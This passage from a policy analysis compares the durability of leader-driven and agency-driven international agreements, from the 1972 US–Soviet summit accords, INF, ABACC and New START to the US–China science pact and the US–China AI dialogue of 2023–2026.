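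Much of this cooperation has suffered since 2022. Williams and Marquant (2025) interviewed dozens of American and Russian scientists and conservationists about work in the Arctic. Governments have suspended hundreds of projects there, including some on wildlife that both countries share. But American and Russian crews have kept flying to the International Space Station, which neither side can easily run alone.

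The Basic Principles of Relations was the work of the leaders more than any other agreement signed that week. Kissinger reviewed the draft with Brezhnev and Gromyko in April. At the summit, Nixon confided to Brezhnev that he had not yet told his secretary of state about it, and Brezhnev arranged for the text to be introduced in a way that spared Nixon embarrassment. The two leaders promised to show restraint and to prevent situations that could dangerously worsen their relations. The Soviets prized the declaration because it implied that they were the Americans' equals.

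The Basic Principles agreement, signed in May 1972, had no committee, review process or definition of restraint. Nixon and Brezhnev, who signed it, were both still in office when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. Brezhnev warned that the Soviet Union might send troops to the region on its own, and the United States put its forces on worldwide alert.

### The results side by side

The counts run to the end of each agreement, or to late 2026 if it is still in force.

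| Agreement | Main route | Form | New US presidents | New leaders in Moscow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Mixed | Senate treaty | 6 | 5 | US withdrew in 2002 |
| Interim Agreement | Back channel, then delegations | Executive agreement approved by Congress | 2 | 0 | Expired in 1977; limits mostly kept until 1986 |
| Incidents at Sea | Navies | Executive agreement | 10 | 5 | In force; no announced review since 2021 |
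| Space; science | Agencies | Executive agreements | 3 | 0 | Lapsed in 1982 |
| Environment | Agencies | Executive agreement | 5 | 4 | Replaced in 1994 |
| Basic Principles | Leaders and Kissinger | Political commitment | 0 | 0 | Little restraint in the 1973 crisis |

The comparison holds constant the two leaders, the two states and their relations at the time of signing. The agreements also went through the same later shocks and, for as long as each lasted, the same changes of leader. Reagan inherited both the navies' agreement and the space agreement at the same low point in relations, but kept only the navies' agreement. His hostility to Moscow therefore cannot explain why he kept one and not the other.

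The navies' agreement lasted longest and the leaders' declaration failed first, which on its own favours the bureaucracy-driven route. But agencies also made the space and science agreements, and those lasted only ten years. The agency-made agreements that survived 1982 differed from the rest in their renewal clauses. Whoever writes it, an agreement that continues when nobody acts is safer than one that needs a hostile president's signature to continue.

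Comparing agreements from one summit does not control for their subjects. Leaders chose nuclear weapons for the back channel and left ships, satellites and pollution to officials, so the selection of subjects that distorts statistical studies also affects this comparison. Neither navy had much to gain from a collision, whereas missile defence offered a later president a weapon that many of his supporters wanted.

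The agreements also differed in legal form, but the most formal one did not last the longest. The only Senate treaty in the group is also the only agreement that an American president formally renounced. An executive agreement that no legislature voted on is still in force after ten changes of president.

The biggest difference between the two agreements was their stakes. Breaking the navies' rules might lead to the loss of a ship, and the other side would know within hours. Leaving the ABM Treaty meant changing the nuclear balance, and Bush did it in public after a long political campaign. No president has had a comparable reason to spend a day on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, so its long record is evidence only of how well officials protect an agreement from neglect and bad relations.

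## Agreements that leaders began and agencies built

Some decisions need a president, because no admiral or assistant secretary can give up a class of missiles or open an enrichment plant to a rival. The leaders then have to hand the decision over to officials, who can keep carrying it out after the leaders have left office. A full handover has six steps. The leaders write down what they want, name the agencies responsible, and have them negotiate a text. The governments fund the work, set up a standing body to handle complaints, and set a date to review the agreement. Four mixed agreements completed most of these steps, but only the one between Argentina and Brazil has lasted without serious damage.

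### The INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The dispute behind it began in the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union started replacing its older missiles aimed at western Europe with the SS-20, which was mobile and carried three warheads. In December 1979 NATO announced that it would deploy 572 American missiles in Europe and offered Moscow talks on limiting both sides' missiles.

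The first American proposal came from the Pentagon, where Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, pushed in 1981 for a "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviets scrapped all their missiles of this type. The State Department wanted room to settle for less, since Moscow had little reason to trade existing missiles for ones the Americans had not yet deployed. Reagan sided with the Pentagon and announced the zero option that November. Perle's critics suspected that he liked it because he expected the Soviets to refuse.

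The Soviets refused, and officials could not resolve the dispute. In July 1982 the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the Jura mountains. It would have allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe, but neither government accepted it. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived in Europe, and talks did not resume until 1985.

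At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev got further in two days than the delegations had in five years. Nitze and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, led a working group that talked through the night. The next day the leaders agreed to remove all these missiles from Europe and to keep only 100 warheads each elsewhere. But Gorbachev would accept this only as part of a package that confined Reagan's space-based missile defence programme to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and they left without a joint statement.

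Gorbachev dropped that condition in February 1987, and in July he gave up the last 100 warheads too. By then the two foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, were negotiating steadily between summits. According to the Cambridge alumni magazine CAM (2016), they met more than 40 times before and between the four Reagan–Gorbachev summits, which linked the leaders' "intense but sporadic encounters" to the regular work of their ministries.

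The hardest remaining question was how to check compliance. The United States had demanded inspections almost anywhere at short notice. When the Soviets began to accept this, American agencies and arms manufacturers realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American sites, and in August 1987 Washington limited its demand to sites on an agreed list. Officials still disagreed. Vaynman recounts that on 10 September they brought Reagan a list of unresolved issues in Miami, with verification at the top.

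Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty that December, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. The Defense Department set up an On-Site Inspection Agency. Inspectors could visit listed sites at short notice, and for up to 13 years each side could keep a permanent team outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

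The INF Treaty had no end date, but its inspections expired in May 2001. The Special Verification Commission, where either side could raise a complaint, did not meet between 2003 and 2016. In those years Russia lost interest in the treaty. Putin complained in 2007 that Russia had given up missiles its neighbours were free to build. By the American account, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, the next year. The Obama administration raised the tests privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014. Russia denied the charge and said American missile-defence launchers in Romania broke the treaty. Trump, who also wanted to be free to match China's missiles, gave notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

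Extending inspections might not have saved the INF Treaty. American intelligence found the 9M729 without them, and inspectors could visit only listed sites. A commission that met every year could have taken up the complaint while the missile was still in testing, but by the 2016 meeting Russia was almost ready to deploy it. The U.S. officials most likely to press for such meetings no longer had an agency of their own. Albertson (2024), in *Aligning Arms Control with the New Security Environment*, argues that closing the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1999 removed the one body that united the field. Separate teams then looked after separate treaties, and some of the treaties lost the wider coalition that had defended them.

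Analysts can reasonably code the INF Treaty as bureaucracy-driven or leader-driven. It is bureaucracy-driven if they go by the first proposal, since Perle's zero option became the central term, and leader-driven if they go by the decisive concessions, which Gorbachev made partly against the wishes of his own generals. It fits the mixed group best, because leaders unblocked the talks and agencies then wrote the terms and ran the inspections. The treaty lasted 31 years, surviving four new American presidents and one new leader in Moscow before collapsing under their successors. In a sample of a few dozen agreements, moving it from one group to the other could change which group looks more durable.

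### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil both built secret enrichment plants under military governments, and neither opened all its nuclear sites to inspection. Civilians returned to power in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. In November of that year the new presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, met at the border town of Foz do Iguaçu and issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy. It created a working group under the foreign ministries, with members from the countries' nuclear agencies and companies. The military governments had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, so some of the members already knew one another.

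The presidents then used their own visits as a kind of inspection. Alfonsín showed Sarney the Argentine enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and Sarney showed Alfonsín the Brazilian navy's plant at Iperó in April 1988. They issued a declaration after each visit, and the Iperó declaration turned the working group into a permanent committee.

Alfonsín and Sarney had both left office before the process produced a binding agreement. Carlos Menem, from the rival Peronist party, replaced Alfonsín in 1989, and Fernando Collor, who had campaigned against Sarney's government, took over in Brazil in 1990. By then the two countries had only declarations and a committee, which is about as weak as a leader-driven arrangement can be. But the committee had kept meeting, and it gave the new presidents a plan they could adopt as their own. In November 1990 Menem and Collor announced a common system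 of accounting for nuclear material and told their officials to negotiate with the IAEA.

A treaty signed in July 1991 set up the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in Rio de Janeiro. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites, usually alongside the IAEA. The inspectors are specialists on loan from the two countries' nuclear organisations. A Brazilian and an Argentine alternate in the top post each year, and the two governments split the budget equally. An agreement between the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA took effect in 1994.

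ABACC's inspections continued while Brazil and Argentina each changed presidents seven times between 1992 and 2023, not counting the Argentine stand-ins who served for a few days during the crisis of December 2001. Several of the new presidents brought in a different governing coalition, and some pairs of presidents strongly disliked each other. Jair Bolsonaro stayed away from Alberto Fernández's inauguration in 2019, and Javier Milei called Lula da Silva corrupt and a communist while campaigning in 2023.

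In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant from IAEA inspectors, saying it wanted to protect the design. ABACC helped work out a procedure that let the inspectors track the uranium going in and out without seeing the whole centrifuge.

ABACC's record is partly due to easy conditions. Neither country had a bomb to give up, their old rivalry was fading, and they were building a common market. No Argentine or Brazilian president has yet had much to gain from leaving. Stronger evidence comes from 1989 and 1990, when both signers had left office and only a committee of officials was keeping the policy in place.

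### New START

In 2009 the United States and Russia needed to replace START I, which would expire on 5 December. Its inspections gave each side most of its direct access to the other's long-range forces. On 1 April Obama and Medvedev met in London and gave their negotiators written instructions, which the White House published. The new agreement was to cover strategic offensive arms, set levels below those of the Moscow Treaty, and include verification based on experience with START I. The negotiators had to report by July. An American official told reporters that the paper was "the instructions for how we're going to get this treaty done", according to a transcript on the website of the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

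The wording itself settled a question about what to limit. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said the phrase "strategic offensive arms" marked a change in the American position. The Bush administration had wanted to limit only deployed warheads, while Moscow also wanted limits on the missiles and bombers that carry them.

In Moscow on 6 July, the presidents signed a second document, *The Joint Understanding for The Start Follow On Treaty* (The White House, 2009). It listed ten elements, including inspections, data exchanges, a body to resolve implementation questions, and a ten-year term. The presidents narrowed the warhead limit to between 1,500 and 1,675 but left the limit on missiles and bombers at between 500 and 1,100, roughly the gap between the Russian and American positions. The delegations settled on 1,550 warheads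 and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, says that such treaties usually take years and that she had from April to December. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Negotiating with Russia and the Art of the Nuclear Arms Deal*, she calls that early pressure vital to the result and explains that the presidents' directive limited the talks to strategic offensive weapons. The Foreign Service Journal's 2021 review of her book describes an exhausted Russian delegation that refused to work until it got a break in Moscow. Putin, then prime minister, nearly wrecked the talks at one point. The delegations missed the December deadline, and the presidents signed the treaty in April 2010.

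Gottemoeller also had to negotiate with the Senate, and she says it is a toss-up whether the Senate or the Russians were harder. In the Carnegie Council's *Negotiating the New START Treaty* (2021), she recalls Colin Powell, a Republican former secretary of state and chairman of the Joint Chiefs, questioning her for half an hour because he wanted every detail of the limits and inspections before he would back the treaty. A president could not have answered those questions, and Powell's support mattered because the treaty needed Republican votes.

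New START took effect in February 2011. Trump disliked it when he first came to office, but his administration carried it out, and both countries met the limits by the 2018 deadline. Trump would not extend it without further conditions, so when Biden took office on 20 January 2021 the treaty had 16 days left. Biden and Putin agreed on an extension within a week. Biden did not need a new Senate vote because the treaty allowed one extension of up to five years.

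The treaty then broke down without a change of leader. Both sides had stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. After invading Ukraine, Russia refused in August 2022 to let inspections restart, and in November it called off a meeting of the treaty's standing body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. In February 2023 Putin, who had approved the treaty's extension two years earlier, suspended Russia's participation. He blamed American support for Ukraine but said that Russia would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty had survived Trump's first term, but the war kept the officials who ran it from restarting inspections.

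On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Gottemoeller described this as a "handshake between the two presidents", according to The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. The Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026) reports that Trump first called it a good idea but never formally replied, and that in January he told The New York Times, "If it expires, it expires". *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes a last attempt in Abu Dhabi, where representatives of the two countries reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

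Because New START had a fixed end date, Trump could end it by doing nothing. If it had been open-ended, as the INF Treaty was, he would have had to announce a withdrawal, give a reason and wait three months. The one extension had already been used, so the two presidents could not legally prolong the treaty without an amendment, which the Senate would have had to approve. Any simpler arrangement would have been a political commitment without inspections.

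End dates can also help. START I's expiry gave Gottemoeller her deadline in 2009, and both governments worked toward it because they wanted a successor. Replacing New START by its 2026 expiry would have needed similar preparation. In October 2021 Gottemoeller said work on the next treaty had to begin at once, because limits on warheads themselves would require verification methods that nobody had tried. The Biden administration broke off its talks with Russia four months later.

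### The 1979 US–China science agreement

In July 1978 President Carter sent his science adviser, Frank Press, to Beijing with the heads of several technical agencies. Deng Xiaoping, who wanted Chinese students trained abroad, asked Press how many the United States would take, and Press woke Carter in the middle of the night to get an answer. Carter and Deng signed the Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement on 31 January 1979, a few weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations.

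The U.S.-China science and technology agreement is a short general text, and agencies have supplied nearly everything under it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and China's science ministry run it through a joint commission that plans to meet every year. It covers about 30 agreements between particular agencies and 40 more detailed ones, on subjects from farming to nuclear fusion. The US departments of agriculture, energy, and health have the most. Work under these agreements has produced flu surveillance that improves the seasonal vaccine and a long study that helped prevent birth defects, according to *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS.

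The agreement needs renewing about every five years. It has lasted through eight new American presidents and three new Chinese leaders, and Trump's first administration renewed it in 2018 with stronger protection for intellectual property. By then many in Washington thought that China was benefiting more than the United States. American patent officials had identified more than 400 Chinese patents, linked to joint projects, that China had used commercially without any commercial benefit to the United States.

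When the agreement came up for renewal again in August 2023, the Biden administration extended it for six months at a time while negotiating new terms. The agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024. On 13 December, five weeks before Biden left office, the two governments signed a five-year extension. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024), the extension runs from the day of the lapse. Han and Razdan reported in the South China Morning Post that some Republicans immediately attacked the renewal.

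The new text is much narrower, covering only basic research and excluding critical and emerging technologies (McKenzie 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*). CSIS identifies three main changes, all of which the United States wanted. The agreement now covers only work between governments, not universities. Neither side may detain or threaten visiting researchers, or stop them from leaving the country. An annex calls for openness and reciprocity in sharing data, which has been harder to get from China since its 2021 data security law.

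The extension was still in force in late 2026, but the governments seemed to be doing little work under it. CGTN's *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), from Chinese state television, calls the cooperation narrower but continuing, and most of its examples are student visits, seminars and academic forums. In July 2026 the Pentagon expanded its list of foreign institutions it accuses of problematic activities. The list now has 130 names, 88 of them Chinese, including Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). The list does not change the agreement, but it discourages the scientists whose work the agreement was supposed to help.

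### Where the handovers were incomplete

| Step | INF Treaty | Argentina and Brazil | New START | US–China science agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written mandate | None from Reykjavik | Declarations of 1985 and 1990 | London and Moscow papers, 2009 | The 1979 agreement itself |
| Named agencies | Foreign ministries, then inspection agencies | Foreign ministries and nuclear commissions | Delegations from several agencies | White House science office and Chinese science ministry |
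| Text | Detailed; inspections ended in 2001 | 1991 treaty, then a four-way agreement with the IAEA | Detailed, with inspections | General, with about 70 agreements beneath it |
| Budget | Paid by each side, mostly from defence funds | Equal shares from both governments | Paid by each side, mostly from defence funds | None of its own |
| Standing body | Commission, idle from 2003 to 2016 | ABACC | Commission, which Russia stopped attending in 2022 | Joint commission |
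| Review date | None | None | Expiry in 2021, then 2026 | Expiry about every five years |

The lack of a mandate after Reykjavik delayed the INF Treaty but did not weaken it, because Shultz and Shevardnadze kept meeting and Gorbachev kept making concessions. A mandate matters more when nobody is already negotiating. In London in 2009, the presidents gave their delegations a subject, a ceiling and a date for reporting back. On the day New START expired, Trump posted that "our Nuclear Experts" should work on a better treaty, but did not say what it should cover or when they should finish. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have started "yesterday" because they would be long and need experts (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). The Shenzhen declaration promised a dialogue but did not include the "clear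 directives" to start expert talks that NTI had hoped for the day before in *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026).

The science agreement's weak point was funding. Each agency pays for joint projects out of its own budget, so Congress or an unsympathetic president can stop the work without changing the agreement. In 2011 Congress barred the White House science office, which runs the American side, from spending anything on bilateral activities with China. Government auditors found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on talks with Chinese officials. Congress later allowed such spending if the office first certified that the activities posed no security risk. More recently the National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of American medical research, has stopped grant recipients from passing money to foreign collaborators. CSIS considers cuts to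 American research funding a bigger threat to this cooperation than anything in the agreement's new text.

Defence departments paid for the inspections under the INF Treaty and New START, and that money was much safer. The agency that the Pentagon created for the INF inspections became part of a larger one in 1998, which later supplied the American inspectors for New START. This continuity is now at risk. *Negotiating with Putin's Russia* (Albertson 2021) lists experienced officials and constant contact between delegations among the advantages that American negotiators were already losing before inspections stopped for good.

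The two nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, INF and New START, each had a standing commission that could meet only if both governments sent people. The INF commission fell idle when neither side asked for a meeting, and Russia stayed away from New START's. ABACC has its own staff, office and inspection schedule, so its work continues unless a president stops it. That may be the most useful difference among the four, though a joint agency would be much harder to create for two countries with thousands of warheads aimed at each other.

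A review date is the one step that can do harm. New START and the science agreement both end unless the governments act, and each nearly ended early because a deadline fell around a change of president. A review without an expiry, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's five-yearly conference, can fail repeatedly and leave the obligations in place, but it puts less pressure on governments to update the terms. Congress once required this kind of review for the science agreement. The State Department and other agencies had to report every two years on how China was benefiting from it, until Congress repealed the requirement in 2016. Seven years later, American officials missed a deadline for rewriting the agreement.

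The agreement next expires in August 2029, about seven months after a new American president takes office. The last renewal took about 16 months to negotiate, so officials would probably have to start on the next one in 2028, before they know who that president will be.

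## US–China commitments on AI since 2023

When Donald Trump returned to the White House on 20 January 2025, the US–China science agreement was almost 46 years old, and the AI commitments he inherited from Joe Biden were between two months and two years old. Biden and Xi Jinping had made two of these commitments personally. American officials had negotiated three more with governments other than China's. Trump's return changed the governing coalition, because he had different supporters and wanted much lighter AI regulation.

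### What Biden and Xi promised each other

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met at the Filoli estate south of San Francisco on 15 November 2023, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). In the Los Angeles Times report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he thought Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, sincerely wanted a channel but felt less urgency than the Americans did.

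The two governments held their only meeting under this agreement in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the science, industry, planning and internet agencies. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls on chips.

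In public, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". But the talks produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

Analysts blame the delegations for the talks' drift to trade but disagree about what was wrong with them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes generalists on both sides, backed by no institution that had authority over advanced models or could test them. Either account could explain the drift, but Beijing also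 had good reason to raise chip controls whoever attended, because they were the American AI policy that hurt it most.

Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, and the two governments agreed to arrange a second round of AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. They had not held it when Biden left office five months later.

The other promise came from Biden's last meeting with Xi, in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the election. The two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published this in nearly the same words. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment in 2022, so it required nothing new of Washington. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the statement was not a formal agreement, because neither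 country's restraint depended on the other's. In their view, the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it.

### What Trump did with the two promises

During the transition, Sullivan urged the incoming team to continue the AI talks. He told the Los Angeles Times that the team's view was "far more laissez-faire" and that it did not seem very interested. No second round followed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

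Biden and Xi's agreement had no calendar, no secretariat and no date for the next meeting, so when nobody on the American side continued it, it lapsed without Trump having to withdraw. According to Asia Society, both the Geneva channel and the State Department envoy's position disappeared in the transition, mainly because the talks had relied on generalist diplomats and White House staff. The White House staff were the most certain to leave with Biden, because a new president replaces much of the National Security Council staff, while a navy or an inspection agency keeps most of its employees.

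Sullivan's explanation is simpler, since a president who wanted the talks could have appointed new people to run them. The talks were also weak before Trump arrived. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a review published three months into his term by Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, called the outcomes modest. Both leaders who started the talks were still in power for the eight months between Geneva and the inauguration, but they held no second round. Turnover therefore ended talks that they had already neglected.

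The nuclear statement did better, and in mid-2026 Asia Society still counted it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Its survival is hard to interpret because neither military wants software to launch its missiles, so both can easily keep the promise without changing what they do. Outsiders also cannot check whether either country is complying, because both keep the details of their nuclear command systems secret.

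### Three arrangements that officials made

The State Department launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. Governments that endorse it promise to test military AI systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but officials dropped that passage in the November 2023 revision. Biden and Xi adopted the same idea in Lima a year later. Officials from the endorsing countries met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups. By the end of 2024 nearly 60 governments had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

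It is unclear how much of this work has continued under Trump. A president can abandon a political commitment by no longer sending anyone to its meetings, which leaves no document for outsiders to find. The administration has shown little enthusiasm for similar texts. In February 2026, about 35 of the 85 governments at a conference in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a separate declaration on military AI, but the United States did not. Declining to endorse a new text is different from renouncing an old one, though, so the State Department's declaration cannot be counted as either kept or dropped.

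The Commerce Department's project has left a clearer record. The department founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. The institute brought similar bodies together in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's ten founding members included Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China.

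Trump revoked the executive order behind the institute on his first day in office. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and refocused it on national security risks and on protecting American companies from foreign regulation. That December the international network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

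The institute had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and by mid-2026 it also had them with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. All the agreements remain voluntary. Asia Society recounts that in April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the administration. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being.

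Trump's administration kept the institute and its engineers but changed its name and purpose and controls it more closely. Routine technical work mostly continued while the political goals changed, roughly as one would expect under a sceptical president. The work's usefulness to a government more concerned with hackers and weapons than with AI safety in general also helped. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency likewise began classified tests of Anthropic's models under Biden, in April 2024, and now does them regularly.

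The third arrangement is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Officials from the Council's 46 member states and several other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, negotiated it over about two years. It requires countries that join to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights and the rule of law. However, it lets each government choose how to apply this to private companies, and it exempts national security. The United States signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature.

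The convention would have been the only binding agreement of the five, but it also took the longest to produce, so the United States had signed but not ratified it when Biden left office. A signature alone does not make a country a party, so Trump had no binding obligation under the convention. It is unclear what his State Department intends to do with the signature.

### Why the talks restarted

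Trump's administration reversed its position in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced on 7 April that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software and would not be released to the public. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the heads of large American banks about their exposure, and then advised colleagues that the government should review future models before release, according to the Los Angeles Times.

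In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Beijing at first suspected American hype, then became concerned that American firms would build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China while Chinese networks remained exposed.

Officials from the two governments quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May. A senior American official told reporters beforehand that its form was "yet to be determined". During the summit, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails but that agreeing on them was hard while the two countries were competing. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists.

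On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington issued no matching formal statement, so for four months the American commitment consisted of remarks in television interviews.

This agreement is narrowly leader-driven by the definitions used for the older agreements. Officials did the preparatory work, and it is uncertain who first suggested the channel. But the presidents made the agreement, and Bessent has run it more as Trump's chosen envoy on China than as the head of a department with AI expertise. The agreement would become mixed if agencies wrote detailed terms and took over the work.

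### The September talks in New York

Bessent had predicted talks could begin within four to eight weeks of the summit, according to Quartz (2026), but they took about eighteen to start. In July China was still deciding which ministries to send, and wanted the discussion to be technical rather than political. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who expected that the first meeting would not solve any major problem. He thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models).

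The agencies with some technical knowledge made contact first. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, on the sidelines of a G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. Both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies there.

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss tariffs, trade and AI. This was the first official US–China discussion of AI under Trump. Despite its headline, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives the subject a single sentence: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues."

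In both governments, diplomats and security officials led the AI talks in 2024, and the officials in charge of the trade war led them in 2026. This change gives the talks powerful sponsors who meet often and can reach their presidents. It also puts AI risk in the same negotiations as tariffs and chips, where either side can hold up progress on one subject to gain on another.

### The Washington texts

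Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government afterwards published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both. The White House said the two countries had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

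| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No formal text; Trump and Bessent mentioned it in interviews | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September: name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Washington: next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Washington: channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
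| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails"; humans involved in major military decisions | Xi called for closer contact, preventing AI risks and keeping AI under human control |

In their September texts, both governments describe the purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits and promise a channel for incidents. Both also refer to the "next" exchange, so they evidently count New York as the first.

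The most visible difference is the name, though Triolo had hoped for at least a shared definition. The White House said the two presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese government continued to write "AI". This probably makes no practical difference while Trump is president, because his officials use the two terms interchangeably. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A later administration could read the text that way and conclude that an accident with an ordinary model was outside the channel's scope.

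In their passages on the channel, neither government defines an incident or says how soon one side must warn the other or who answers. By contrast, the 1963 hotline agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union had an annex specifying the cable route, the equipment and the language of the messages.

The summit also produced a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces. In ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, says that personal diplomacy matters. He adds that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis mechanisms suggests an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". A handover from leaders to agencies would look like this, but whether one has begun depends on who met after the summit.

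### The meeting in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi would "advance" the new dialogue, according to the Reuters report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Six days later the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, the issue that had stalled the Geneva talks.

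Trump and Xi met on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. They were warm in public, holding hands and briefly hugging, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump told NBC that they agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for SI but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology.

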